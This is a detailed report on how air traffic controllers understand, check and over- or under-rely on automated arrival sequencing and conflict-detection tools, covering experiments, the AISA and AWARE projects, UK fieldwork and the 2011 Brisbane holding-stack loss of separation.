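A controller can also misread a list's sort order while looking directly at it. Suppose three flights are holding at 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 feet, and a window lists them with the highest at the top, matching the stack. The lowest should leave first. A controller used to seeing the next arrival on the top line takes the top flight to be next and clears it to descend from 11,000 feet through two occupied levels. The radar display shows the aircraft underneath, but the controller has to weigh it against an expectation that the list seems to support. Samardžić and colleagues warn that preconceptions help people build mental models but can also lead to errors of comprehension, which confirmation bias can stop people from correcting.

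This kind of misreading can go unnoticed for a long time if two sort orders usually agree. A list sorted by estimated time over a fix will often match the landing order when the tool works on first come, first served. Each shift in which the orders match appears to confirm the misreading, until a reordering makes them differ. A misunderstanding about a display called the Hold Window preceded a loss of separation at Brisbane in 2011.

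A controller who reads the order correctly may still change it because the list doesn't show the reason for it. Suppose a supervisor has reserved four minutes for a runway inspection, but the arrival list shows only a gap between the fifth and sixth flights. The approach controller takes the gap for wasted runway time and brings the sixth flight in early. The flight then has to break off its final approach because the inspection vehicle is still on the runway. The list would have looked the same if the airport had cancelled the inspection and nobody had removed the entry, and in that case closing the gap would have improved the plan.

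Not knowing the reason also leads to bad predictions. In the four-aircraft example, H2 is already waiting for the wake gap behind H1, so it would have to arrive about 66 seconds later before the old order became the better one again. A controller who thought H2 had moved ahead because it was early might expect a slight speed reduction to put it back. The controller would slow the aircraft, see no change in the list and perhaps conclude that the tool is erratic.

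Sometimes the controller's picture is more accurate than the tool's. A crew asks to fly around a thunderstorm, and the controller agrees over the radio. If the detour adds 14 miles at 420 knots, the flight will arrive two minutes later than planned. The tool still predicts from the filed route, so its estimate stays too early until someone enters the new route or the aircraft's track shows the difference. The controller already plans to let the next flight go first, and following the list instead would be over-reliance. Everyone else who reads the list still expects the old order.

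Åsa Svensson, whose work Samardžić and colleagues describe, uses "boundary awareness" to mean knowing the conditions that limit another team member, including an automated one. For a controller using an arrival manager, this means knowing that the tool has no access to the radio conversation. It also means knowing which of the tool's inputs are stale, which is harder because the display may show old and new estimates in the same typeface.

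Two controllers with the same display can have different landing orders in mind even if neither misreads it. For example, the en route controller checks the list at 10:02, sees aircraft A ahead of aircraft B and sets their speeds accordingly. At 10:03 the tool reverses them. The approach controller looks at 10:04 and prepares for B to arrive first. If one controller then phones the other and asks for "number two" to keep its speed up, the two will have different aircraft in mind. The mismatch lasts until one of them checks the list again or mentions a call sign.

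### Measuring the divergence

The standard way to test a controller's picture of the traffic is to stop the simulation and ask questions about it. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter does this without warning and blanks the screens. To test awareness of a sequence, the experimenter could ask the controller to write down the next six flights in order and how much time each must lose. A researcher can then compare the answers with the tool's plan at that moment, or ask two controllers the same questions at the same time.

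SAGAT tests what a person can recall, and a controller has little reason to memorise a list that is always on the screen. A wrong answer may mean only that the controller would normally look up the answer. SAGAT can also miss short divergences. If a controller fails to notice a change for 40 seconds during a one-hour run, four random stops have about a 4 percent chance of catching it. Experimenters can instead stop the run just after a change, but participants may learn the pattern and start checking the list more often than they would at work.

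The alternative is to question controllers while the traffic keeps moving. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues did this in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, a NASA simulation study with eight retired controllers. In one condition, the controllers found and resolved conflicts themselves. In the other, software found the conflicts, and the radar display hid all traffic until the software found one. Every three minutes, the screen showed a question about workload, then a yes-or-no question about the traffic.

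The share of correct answers ranged from about 70 to 78 percent, depending on the condition and the amount of traffic, and did not differ significantly between the conditions. But the controllers took longer to answer correctly when software did the detecting, 7.1 seconds against 6.1. This delay suggests they had a weaker grasp of the traffic, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Mercer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin because the difference is so small. Some questions probably also arrived while the radar display was blank, which would slow anyone who wanted to look up the answer. The yes-or-no format also makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret, because someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 75 percent, almost the same as these controllers.

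Questions about the future come closer to testing whether a controller understands the tool. An experimenter might ask which flight the tool will move next, or whether the order would change if one flight lost another ten seconds. The percentage of correct answers can mislead, because if the order stays the same in 95 of every 100 intervals, a person who always predicts no change will be right 95 percent of the time and miss every change. The controller can also affect the result by slowing an aircraft after answering. A correct prediction might come from habit, so it does not prove that the controller knows why the tool chose that order.

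A controller's remembered order can also be compared with the tool's by counting the pairs of aircraft that the two put in opposite order. For n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the divergence is

D = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the four-aircraft example, the new order reverses H2's position relative to M1 and M2, so two of the six pairs differ and D is 0.33. D is 0 when the orders are identical and 1 when one is the complete reverse of the other.

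The count treats every pair alike, although a swap between the next two landings is far more urgent than one between the last two on the list. It also ignores time. If a supervisor cuts the landing rate from 30 an hour to 24, the average gap grows from two minutes to two and a half, and in a continuous queue the tenth aircraft lands four and a half minutes later. A controller who missed the change would still have every pair in the right order. A useful test would also record errors in the target times.

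Self-ratings are the easiest measure of awareness to collect and probably the weakest, because, as Samardžić and colleagues point out, people cannot rate their awareness of something they have not noticed. Performance is an imperfect substitute. In Willems and Heiney's simulations, more automation lowered measured awareness overall, but when expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. A good tool can keep traffic moving well while the controller understands less of it, and this loss of understanding may not show until the tool is wrong.

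### AISA: a machine model of the traffic

Two European projects have worked on the machine's side of the problem. AISA, which ended in 2022, built a system to monitor en route traffic alongside a controller. The system did not sequence arrivals, so it is relevant to shared awareness in general but only indirectly to arrival managers.

AISA stored its data in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relationships between them, such as the level each flight is cleared to. A reasoning program then applied rules that the developers had written from expert knowledge of controllers' procedures. One rule checked whether a climbing flight would reach the level agreed with the next sector in time. For example, a flight with 3,000 feet to climb and 20 miles to go at 450 knots needs to climb at 1,125 feet per minute, and the system flagged the flight if it was climbing more slowly. To detect conflicts,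 AISA instead used a machine-learning module trained on past traffic to predict how close each pair of aircraft would come, and the rules filtered out pairs that would pass far apart.

The project automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it had defined. According to CORDIS, processing each snapshot of the traffic takes about five seconds, similar to the refresh interval of a controller's display.

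To compare the system with people, Samardžić and colleagues had 20 licensed controllers work simulated traffic at the Swiss air navigation company Skyguide. The scenarios included planted problems, such as a crew that flew past its cleared level or ignored a speed instruction. The researchers randomly chose 20 of the 80 main exercises and counted lapses on five checks.

| Situation to catch | Occasions | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
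|---|---|---|---|
| Flight not following its clearance | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Flight due for transfer to the next sector | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| New flight calling in on the radio | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Flight affected by restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft in conflict | 78 | 16 | 10 |

The comparison favours the system because the researchers judged controllers by their actions and the system by its reports. When a flight didn't follow instructions, a controller had to correct it within 30 seconds, while the system only had to report it. A controller who noticed the problem but dealt with something more urgent first would count as having lost awareness. The participants were also using an unfamiliar simulator without all their usual alerts, and each did the work of two people. The system's perfect score on the first four checks mostly confirms that its rules compare recorded values correctly.

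Conflict detection is the more revealing test because it requires a forecast. The system missed fewer conflicts than the controllers, but still missed about one in eight. Samardžić and colleagues conclude that it could identify and complement every human lapse, but their totals don't show whether it caught all 16 conflicts that the controllers missed. If its misses were unrelated to theirs, it would be expected to miss about two of those 16.

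The totals also leave out false alarms. Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) report in *Deliverable 5.2* that both the controllers and the system named conflicts that did not exist, and that the two agreed only partly on which aircraft were in conflict. They put the accuracy of the learned module's predictions at 70 percent and describe some of the predictions as inconsistent. Tomislav Radišić, the project's coordinator, said in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that there had been "no lapses in situational awareness", but his team's count of ten missed conflicts contradicts this.

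In a second experiment, controllers received the system's findings as recorded voice messages. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster with the messages, but that the messages distracted them and added work. Radišić explained that controllers expect only pilots to talk to them, and that some found the information premature. Knowing the machine's assessment also made controllers judge their own awareness more critically. Half the participants were willing to trust future AI tools, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative.

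The complaint about timing matters for sequencing too. A planner benefits from an early warning, but a controller with three urgent tasks may have no use for a warning about a problem ten minutes away. A tool that announced every sequence change immediately would reduce the number of missed changes, but it would also interrupt people over changes it might reverse a minute later.

### AWARE: adding the controller's intent

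AWARE, AISA's successor, adds a model of what the controller is trying to do. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership behind Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, lists it as running from June 2024 to November 2026 on a budget of €1.94 million. Its system tracks where the controller looks and what they enter at the workstation. It then compares this activity with the tasks its traffic model indicates need attention, according to CORDIS's *AI assistant to help human-machine collaboration*. The system can help with the controller's current task or carry out an unrelated one by itself.

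A controller who has not looked at either of two converging aircraft for a minute may have missed them, or may have seen them earlier and judged that they would pass safely. A system that infers awareness from gaze could mistake the second case for the first. It could also wrongly infer that a controller is aware of an aircraft, because people can look directly at something without taking it in. *An explainable eye-tracking-based framework for enhanced level-specific situational awareness recognition* (2026) criticises earlier work for assessing awareness mainly as a whole, without separating perception, comprehension and projection. For an arrival list, gaze could show that a controller had not looked since the last change, but it would be much less useful for identifying one who had read the list carefully and misunderstood its sort order.

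CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* states the project's premise that controllers already understand how their machines operate, but machines don't understand what controllers are doing. An arrival manager plainly lacks that understanding, but the claim about controllers is doubtful, since a controller may know what the tool is for without knowing why it has just moved an aircraft in the sequence. The report lists voice communication as something future work could connect to the system. Until then, a pilot's spoken request would reach the machine's traffic model only if someone typed it in or the aircraft's behaviour revealed it.

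*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of AWARE's software. It describes a conflict module that uses fixed calculations instead of machine learning. The module checks for conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead and also flags pairs of aircraft that will pass within ten miles of each other at similar levels. It tests each proposed solution as if the aircraft began the manoeuvre immediately, 15 seconds later and 30 seconds later. A solution counts as free of conflict only if it works in all three cases, and the module recalculates after 30 seconds.

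In advisory mode, the controller decides what to do with the proposal. In execution mode, the system shows the controller its intended action for a set period, initially 30 seconds, and then carries it out. Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe this step both as autonomous execution after the controller has had notice and as execution once the controller accepts. The difference is crucial if the controller misses the message, because under the first description the system would still issue the instruction to the aircraft, and the controller would still be formally responsible for it.

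The paper applies the module to a specific scenario and does not measure how well controllers understand its proposals. By the end of May 2026, CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness* listed AWARE reports on the project's method for assessing intent and on gaze tracking, but none on validation. The project presented its main results and its simulations with controllers at an open day in Iceland in June, but the account on the University of Zagreb's *Department of Aeronautics* page contains no figures. AWARE has also not published results from its April 2026 trials in Malmö, so it is not known how often the system infers a controller's intent correctly, or whether controllers lose track of traffic less often when they use it.

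## Why controllers follow a wrong output or miss what it leaves out

A controller usually has some way to notice that a sequencing tool is wrong. The radar display shows where the aircraft are, crews report problems over the radio, and a colleague may know something missing from the tool's inputs. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how well people use such evidence when they also have an automated aid that is usually right. Many of the participants were students, and most of the aids detected conflicts or monitored instruments, so most of the results apply to arrival sequencing only by analogy.

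### Omission and commission errors in a landing order

Suppose two arrivals from different directions have landing times four minutes apart, and the list shows that neither needs to be delayed. Their routes cross 60 miles from the airport, where they will pass two miles apart at the same level. The second flight has farther to fly after that, so it still lands four minutes later. The list doesn't show the conflict because it plans only landing times. A controller who works down the list, finds nothing to do and leaves both flights alone makes an omission error.

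Suppose a flight plan records a heavy aircraft as a medium one, so the tool leaves 77 seconds for the medium aircraft behind it when the wake rules require 129. On first contact, the crew adds "heavy" to its call sign, as crews of such aircraft do, and the controller hears it. If the controller still spaces the medium aircraft to the target time on the list, that is a commission error, because the controller has followed the tool despite better evidence.

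Researchers disagree about where automation bias ends and complacency begins. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. Separating the two is more useful for sequencing. A complacent controller checks the radar display too rarely, and a reminder to check it might help. The same reminder would do little for a biased controller, who may check the display but give it too little weight.

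Reliance can also be justified. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a check takes 20 seconds, checking every output takes more than five and a half hours for each error found. A controller with several crews waiting for instructions is right to skip most of those checks. Skipping the check is harder to justify when a crew has just said "heavy", because the controller then has a specific reason to doubt the list.

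### Errors that appear only with an aid

The best-known early tests did not involve controllers. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one such test. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always correct.

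The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on events the aid handled properly, but about two fewer on events it missed and about four fewer on events where its instruction was wrong. The 1999 paper's summary, that people without the aid outperformed those with it, therefore holds for the events on which this aid failed but not for the task as a whole.

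The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81 or 82 percent when it was 94 percent, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors. How far they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map was a better predictor, correlating with commission errors at 0.66. But the students reported this feeling after the task, and those who had followed many instructions may have been describing what they had done.

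Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a partner, saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or were told that they must verify every instruction. Training that explained omission and commission errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

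The result for pairs is relevant to control rooms, where a radar controller and a data controller often work side by side. But the evidence is limited because the second student was also working through 75 multiplication problems, and neither student had a licence, years of practice or responsibility for real aircraft.

### Imperfect aids in simulated air traffic control

Experience does not remove the effect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which controllers and pilots share responsibility for decisions. A conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When the aid was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it. This shows that professionals are vulnerable, but a result for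 a single conflict gives little idea of how often they would make such errors at work.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happens after the automation fails. In the study, 204 undergraduates controlled simulated traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts automatically by moving one of the two aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the participant judged whether they would come too close. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

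The two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts, but those with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft at 450 knots covers about a mile and a half in that time, nearly a third of a five-mile separation minimum. The result fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but made people worse at taking over when it failed. The automation here failed on one conflict in five, so the students had plenty of warning that it might fail again. People might be even slower to notice a first failure after months of reliable operation.

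Griffiths and colleagues could not replicate their group's earlier finding that participants were slower to deal with the automation's next failure when their trust in it rose above their own average. Instead, across both versions, each one-point rise in trust on a ten-point scale increased the odds of resolving a conflict the automation missed by a factor of 1.36. They suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better grasp of when the automation would work. If so, asking controllers how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on it.

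*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which professional controllers faced a more deceptive kind of failure. It analysed data from 17 of the 20 controllers recruited from France's civil aviation university. Each worked dense en route traffic in three eight-minute phases: first with extensive automation, then with ordinary equipment, and finally with the automation back but malfunctioning, so that it marked conflicts as managed without solving them. The ethics approval has a 2017 reference number, so the experiment may be considerably older than the paper.

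The false "managed" label has features of both types of error. The controller fails to act, as in an omission error, but because an output is wrong rather than missing. An arrival list can have the same effect by showing a zero beside a flight that needs to slow down. A wrong output like this may be harder to catch than a missing one, because the display seems to confirm that the flight has already been checked.

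The experiment is better suited to its main purpose, relating performance to brain activity, than to measuring automation bias. Its performance score is an expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating and by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. Controllers who rate themselves lower therefore score higher for the same work. If the expert gives a 4 and the controller answers in two seconds, a self-rating of 4 produces a score of 0.5 and a self-rating of 2 produces a score of 1. The score cannot distinguish a controller who believed the false label from one who was busy elsewhere. The malfunction also always came last, when the controllers were most tired.

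### Attention, first proposals and time pressure

A controller who looks at one display has less time for another. This may be why awareness fell as data controllers looked more at the tool in the FAA simulations by Willems and Heiney. By one comparison, awareness was lowest at the middle level of automation, but other measures showed a loss with full automation and in heavy traffic. Willems and Heiney suggest that the team suffered too, because a data controller who was planning with the tool gave the radar controller less immediate help. The controllers were also new to the tool, so they may have looked at it more than they would with practice.

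Anchoring is another proposed cause. People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to adjust from it, often by too little. A controller shown six flights already in sequence may check only whether the sequence is workable. If they had ordered the flights unaided, they might have noticed that the one listed fourth had reported a fuel problem and should land first.

The evidence for anchoring in air traffic control is indirect. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, one version of the highlighting marked near misses as well as real conflicts, and participants who used it intervened more often when there was no conflict. The highlighting may have made them suspect one, but they also had to judge many more pairs themselves, which gave them more opportunities for a false alarm. A direct test would have some controllers write down their own order before seeing the tool's,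 and compare how often they and the other controllers caught a planted error.

Time pressure can have opposite effects, as Kahn and colleagues note. The best illustration is a NASA simulation of arrivals to Atlanta, which is also the closest of these experiments to sequencing. *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, by Kraut, Mercer and colleagues, examined two of the simulation's retired controllers, called Alpha and Zulu. Each worked the same sector with the same traffic through 17 trials, trying to deliver aircraft to a fix within 25 seconds of their scheduled times. Alpha preferred to build a new route with the software and read it to the crew, while Zulu more often turned an aircraft off its route with a heading and turned it back later.

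In one trial that was much busier than most, Alpha turned aircraft off their routes five times, against an average of about once per trial, and Zulu did so 15 times, against four or five. Both controllers, including the one who liked the tool, moved towards manual control. The experiment's workload scale described a score of five out of six partly as "relying heavily on automation tools", so its designers apparently expected controllers to rely more on automation under pressure.

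The likely reason is that building a route took longer than giving a heading. With an arrival list, following the tool is easier than questioning it. The controller can read the next call sign in a second, while questioning the order means comparing several aircraft and perhaps phoning the sequence manager. Pressure would then encourage the controller to follow the list, although the Atlanta simulation did not test this. The simulation compared only two people, who had about a week to learn the tools, and Alpha may have used the tools partly to help the researchers evaluate them.

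High workload also makes errors harder to catch. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, each one-point rise in workload above a participant's own average reduced the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. This finding needs confirmation, because the group found no such effect in an earlier experiment.

### When a more accurate tool leaves more errors uncaught

If people check a reliable aid less, improving the aid could make the whole system worse. A small constructed model shows when. Let p be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, v the share that the controller checks, and d the chance that checking a wrong output reveals the error. If the controller is equally likely to check right and wrong outputs, the share of outputs that are wrong and go uncaught is

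uncaught errors = p(1 − vd)

The table applies this to an older tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time and a newer one that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

| Tool and checking | p | v | d | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, careful checking | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Newer tool, equally careful checking | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Newer tool, fewer and weaker checks | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
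| Newer tool, fewer but perfect checks | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If the controller checks the newer tool's outputs as often and as well as the older tool's, half as many errors go uncaught. But if the controller checks only half the outputs and has a 70 percent chance of spotting each error in them, uncaught errors rise from 3.8 per 1,000 outputs with the older tool to 6.5 with the newer one. Even if the controller spotted every error in the half they checked, five per 1,000 would go uncaught, which is still more than with the older tool.

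A controller who makes 50 checks a shift finds an error about once a shift with the older tool and once every two shifts with the newer one. Checking then seems less worthwhile, so the controller may check less often (a lower v). The checks may also catch a smaller share of errors (a lower d), because someone who no longer works out the order unaided has less to compare the tool's answer with.

This reversal can happen only to people who already check well. Halving p reduces uncaught errors unless the share of errors that go uncaught, 1 − vd, more than doubles. For the careful controller in the table, that share starts at 19 percent, so it can more than double. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid was wrong on 12 events and the students caught an average of 5.64 of them, or 47 percent. If the aid had been wrong on only six events, the students would have missed at most six errors even without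 checking at all, fewer than the 6.36 they missed on average. Experienced controllers' checking currently catches more errors than these students' did, so they have more to lose from a very reliable tool.

The numbers for the two tools are invented, and experiments like Skitka's measure only the product vd. To separate v from d, a researcher would need to know whether a person had looked at the evidence and missed its meaning or had never looked. The model also weights all errors equally, so a wrong target time that delays a flight by 30 seconds counts the same as one that leads a controller to descend one aircraft into another. It ignores the time controllers gain for other work when they check less.

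### Checking habits in UK operations rooms

Fieldwork with working controllers gives a more favourable picture than the experiments. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The controllers used software that warned of possible conflicts. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft were never real, and that the skill was in weeding these out. Another said that the tool was right about 90 percent of the time, but that controllers needed to be cautious in situations where they had been "caught out" before.

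Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as "trust contours". A controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others and keeps adjusting the boundaries between them. Much of this knowledge is collective. UK controllers work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern, and pass on tips about what a tool is good for. Different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways.

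*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a second paper from the fieldwork, explains how controllers decide when to doubt a tool. They recognise unusual cases from their own or a colleague's experience, use what they know about how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on tools for a decision.

Such habits would change the model's result because these controllers do not check at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and eight of those ten are among the 100 that the tool produces while storms are disrupting routes. A controller who knows this checks only those 100 and spots 90 percent of the errors among them, which leaves 2.8 errors uncaught on average. An equally skilled controller who checks at random leaves 9.1 errors after checking 100 outputs and 5.5 after checking 500. Knowing where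 the tool is weak can therefore reduce missed errors more than a large amount of extra checking.

The fieldwork cannot show how many errors get through, because controllers can describe the warnings they have learned to distrust but not a wrong output they never noticed. Interviews and observation are good for learning how people check, but experiments with planted errors are better for measuring how often the checks fail. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a controller may know a tool's usual faults very well and still miss a new one.

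Some of these habits would carry over to a sequencing tool with hidden reasons. Controllers could still catch many factual mistakes, such as a wrong aircraft type or a closed runway missing from the settings, by comparing the tool with other sources. The rule against relying solely on a tool would also still apply. Both habits protect separation better than the quality of the order, because the radar display can show that two aircraft are too close but not that a different order would have been better.

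Controllers would find it harder to learn a sequencing tool's weak spots than those of a conflict warning system. They can often tell within minutes that a conflict warning was spurious. A poor landing order is rarely so obvious, because every aircraft still lands, perhaps a minute or two later than necessary, and nobody sees how another order would have turned out. A tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time also gives controllers a tenth as many errors to learn from as one that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the tool uses a learned model, its errors may not fall into categories that a controller would recognise, and retraining could change them, so the tips shared on a watch could describe faults that no longer exist.

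Hidden reasons most directly damage a controller's understanding of how the tool works. A controller who knows that the tool groups heavy aircraft to reduce wake gaps can suspect a wrong weight class when two aircraft swap places for no visible reason. Without that knowledge, the controller would have trouble telling this swap from any other unexplained one.

Procter and Rouncefield similarly argue that controllers need to see enough of an AI agent's behaviour to judge when its actions are appropriate, and that the display should help them do this in real time instead of leaving all the adaptation to them. They consider two roles for an agent: controlling a sector under a controller's supervision, or recommending actions that the controller accepts or rejects. A sequencing tool is closer to the second, which keeps the controller's skills in use. UK controllers must already spend at least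 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and those hours could do less to preserve their skills if they only supervised an agent. The fieldwork did not include such agents, so these recommendations are reasoned but untested.

### Rejecting good advice

Checking can also lead a controller to reject a correct output. If the model's careful controller uses the older tool and rejects 5 percent of the correct outputs they check, then in 1,000 outputs they will catch about 16 wrong ones and reject about 44 correct ones. Most of those rejections would waste only time or fuel, but some could affect safety. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case where bias against automation contributed to harm.

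The controllers in Willems and Heiney's study trusted their tool least in heavy traffic, when its help would have been most useful. Their lower trust may have been partly justified. Although the tool used the same algorithms in light and heavy traffic, an algorithm can perform worse when traffic is heavy, for instance if controllers issue instructions faster than they enter them into the system.

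Ignoring useful support can also increase workload. *The Influence of Automation Support* tested a speed and route advisor at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in a real-time simulation and an operational trial.

The evaluation *The Influence of Automation Support on Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* concludes that controllers needed the support to deliver aircraft more accurately without extra work, and that they must stay involved in the task to maintain their awareness of the traffic.

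It can be hard to tell whether rejecting a sequence change was a mistake. A controller who refused the reordering in the four-aircraft example would have lost less than four seconds of runway time and avoided much work. If the tool often proposes changes this small, controllers may reasonably learn to ignore them, and then also ignore one that closes a two-minute gap or moves a flight away from a blocked runway.

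## From a misread sequence to a loss of separation: Brisbane, 2011

On the morning of 29 July 2011, an Australian controller twice cleared a Boeing 737 to descend through the level of another 737 in the same holding pattern. The controller was working to an order that no longer matched the traffic, and a list on the workstation seemed to confirm it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government agency that investigates transport accidents and incidents, reported on the case in March 2013. No AI was involved, and no software changed the order of the aircraft. The case is relevant to AI sequencing because a display with a hidden rule reinforced the controller's wrong picture of the traffic.

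### How the order changed

The two aircraft, one Qantas and one Virgin Australia, were flying from Melbourne to Brisbane on the same air route. They had to hold at BLAKA, a reporting point about 93 kilometres from Brisbane Airport, until it was their turn to land. The plan put the Virgin aircraft ahead of the Qantas one.

On the way to the hold, the crews could reduce speed but did not have to, so the controller could not be sure how fast each aircraft would fly. If the aircraft in front slows by 40 knots and the one behind does not, a five-mile gap disappears in seven and a half minutes. Assigned speeds, or a report from each crew of the speed it had chosen, would have made the gap predictable.

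The flights then passed from one en route sector to the next, with no recorded verbal coordination between the controllers. Silent handovers are normal in routine traffic. If the transferring controller had mentioned that the speed reductions were optional, the receiving controller would have had a reason to check the order again.

The Qantas aircraft overtook the Virgin aircraft and entered the hold first, at a lower level, and the controller did not notice. The radar display showed both aircraft, but nothing alerted the controller that their order was now the reverse of the order in the plan.

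The next flight to leave a stack should be at the bottom. The controller still had the Virgin aircraft first in the sequence, and so had a reason to bring it down, and cleared it to descend through the level where the Qantas aircraft was. Checking the Qantas aircraft's level would have prevented this. A correct read-back could not reveal the mistake. The controller later gave the Virgin aircraft a second clearance to descend through the same level.

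The Qantas crew spotted the conflict and queried the controller, who then acted to restore separation. By then the two aircraft had come within 3.9 nautical miles and 400 feet of each other, when the rules required at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Crews on a shared frequency can hear the instructions given to other aircraft, and an airliner's traffic display shows roughly where those aircraft are, so a crew sometimes has information that the controller has overlooked.

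An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 400 feet in 16 seconds. The protection from a 3.9-mile gap depends on the geometry. If one aircraft follows another at the same speed, the gap stays the same, but if they fly towards each other at 230 knots each, it closes in about 31 seconds. Aircraft in a hold reverse direction every minute or two, so a constant gap can quickly start to close.

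However, the BLAKA incident is not among the five en route cases that the ATSB's *Loss of separation between aircraft in Australian airspace* (2013) rated as having an elevated risk of collision. The review covered incidents from January 2008 to June 2012.

### The Hold Window

The Hold Window on the controller's workstation sorted holding flights by cleared level, the level to which a controller had most recently cleared each flight. The controller believed it sorted them by departure time, the time each was due to leave the hold. In a well-ordered stack, the two orders are the same.

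An example with invented levels shows what happened when they differed. Suppose the Qantas aircraft is holding at 16,000 feet and the Virgin aircraft at 17,000. The Hold Window lists the Qantas aircraft in the lowest place. The controller, thinking the Virgin aircraft is first, clears it to 15,000 feet and enters the new level. The list immediately moves the Virgin aircraft to the lowest place, although it is still above the Qantas aircraft. A controller who reads the list as a departure order now sees the Virgin aircraft as the next to leave, as the controller already believed.

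In the example, checking the list before issuing the clearance would have helped even someone who misunderstood how it was sorted, because it still showed the Qantas aircraft first. After the controller entered the wrong level, the list reflected that entry, and the same misunderstanding made it look like confirmation.

Bayes' rule shows why this confirmation was worthless. For a controller deciding which aircraft is first,

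odds after seeing the list = odds before × P(list shows Virgin first, if Virgin is first) / P(list shows Virgin first, if Qantas is first)

Suppose the controller is 90 percent sure that the Virgin aircraft is first, which is odds of 9 to 1. If an independent list that is right 95 percent of the time agreed, it would multiply those odds by 19 and raise the controller's confidence to 99.4 percent. If it disagreed, confidence would fall to 32 percent. But after the clearance, the Hold Window would show the Virgin aircraft lowest whichever aircraft was ahead, so seeing it there should leave the controller's confidence at 90 percent.

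Other controllers also misunderstood the sorting, so the problem went beyond one beginner's mistake. A heading that stated the sort rule would have kept the list from seeming to confirm the mistaken order. It probably wouldn't have prevented the first clearance, which came before the list seemed to do so. It might have prevented the second, but we can't tell from the order of events alone how much the controller relied on the list.

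For the same reason, BLAKA is not a clear example of automation bias. The first wrong clearance was not a commission error like those Skitka's students made, because no software had recommended it. The second came closer, because by then the controller had an automated display that seemed to support one order and a radar display that showed another. The list was still correct by its own rule.

### The same mistake with a sequencing tool

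An arrival manager's sequence can also reflect a controller's own actions. If a controller slows a flight because the tool has put it last, the flight's estimated landing time becomes later. A tool that relies on estimates is then more likely to keep the flight last, and the controller may take this as a sign that the tool was right from the start. Unlike the Hold Window, the tool would be responding to a real change in the traffic, but the unchanged sequence would still be little evidence that the original order was good.

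A tool that followed the radar positions at BLAKA would probably have swapped the two aircraft on the list soon after the Qantas aircraft went ahead. The list would then have been right, though the controller might have missed the change. The tool would have given the controller one more chance to catch the mistake, but only if they looked at the list before clearing the Virgin aircraft to descend.

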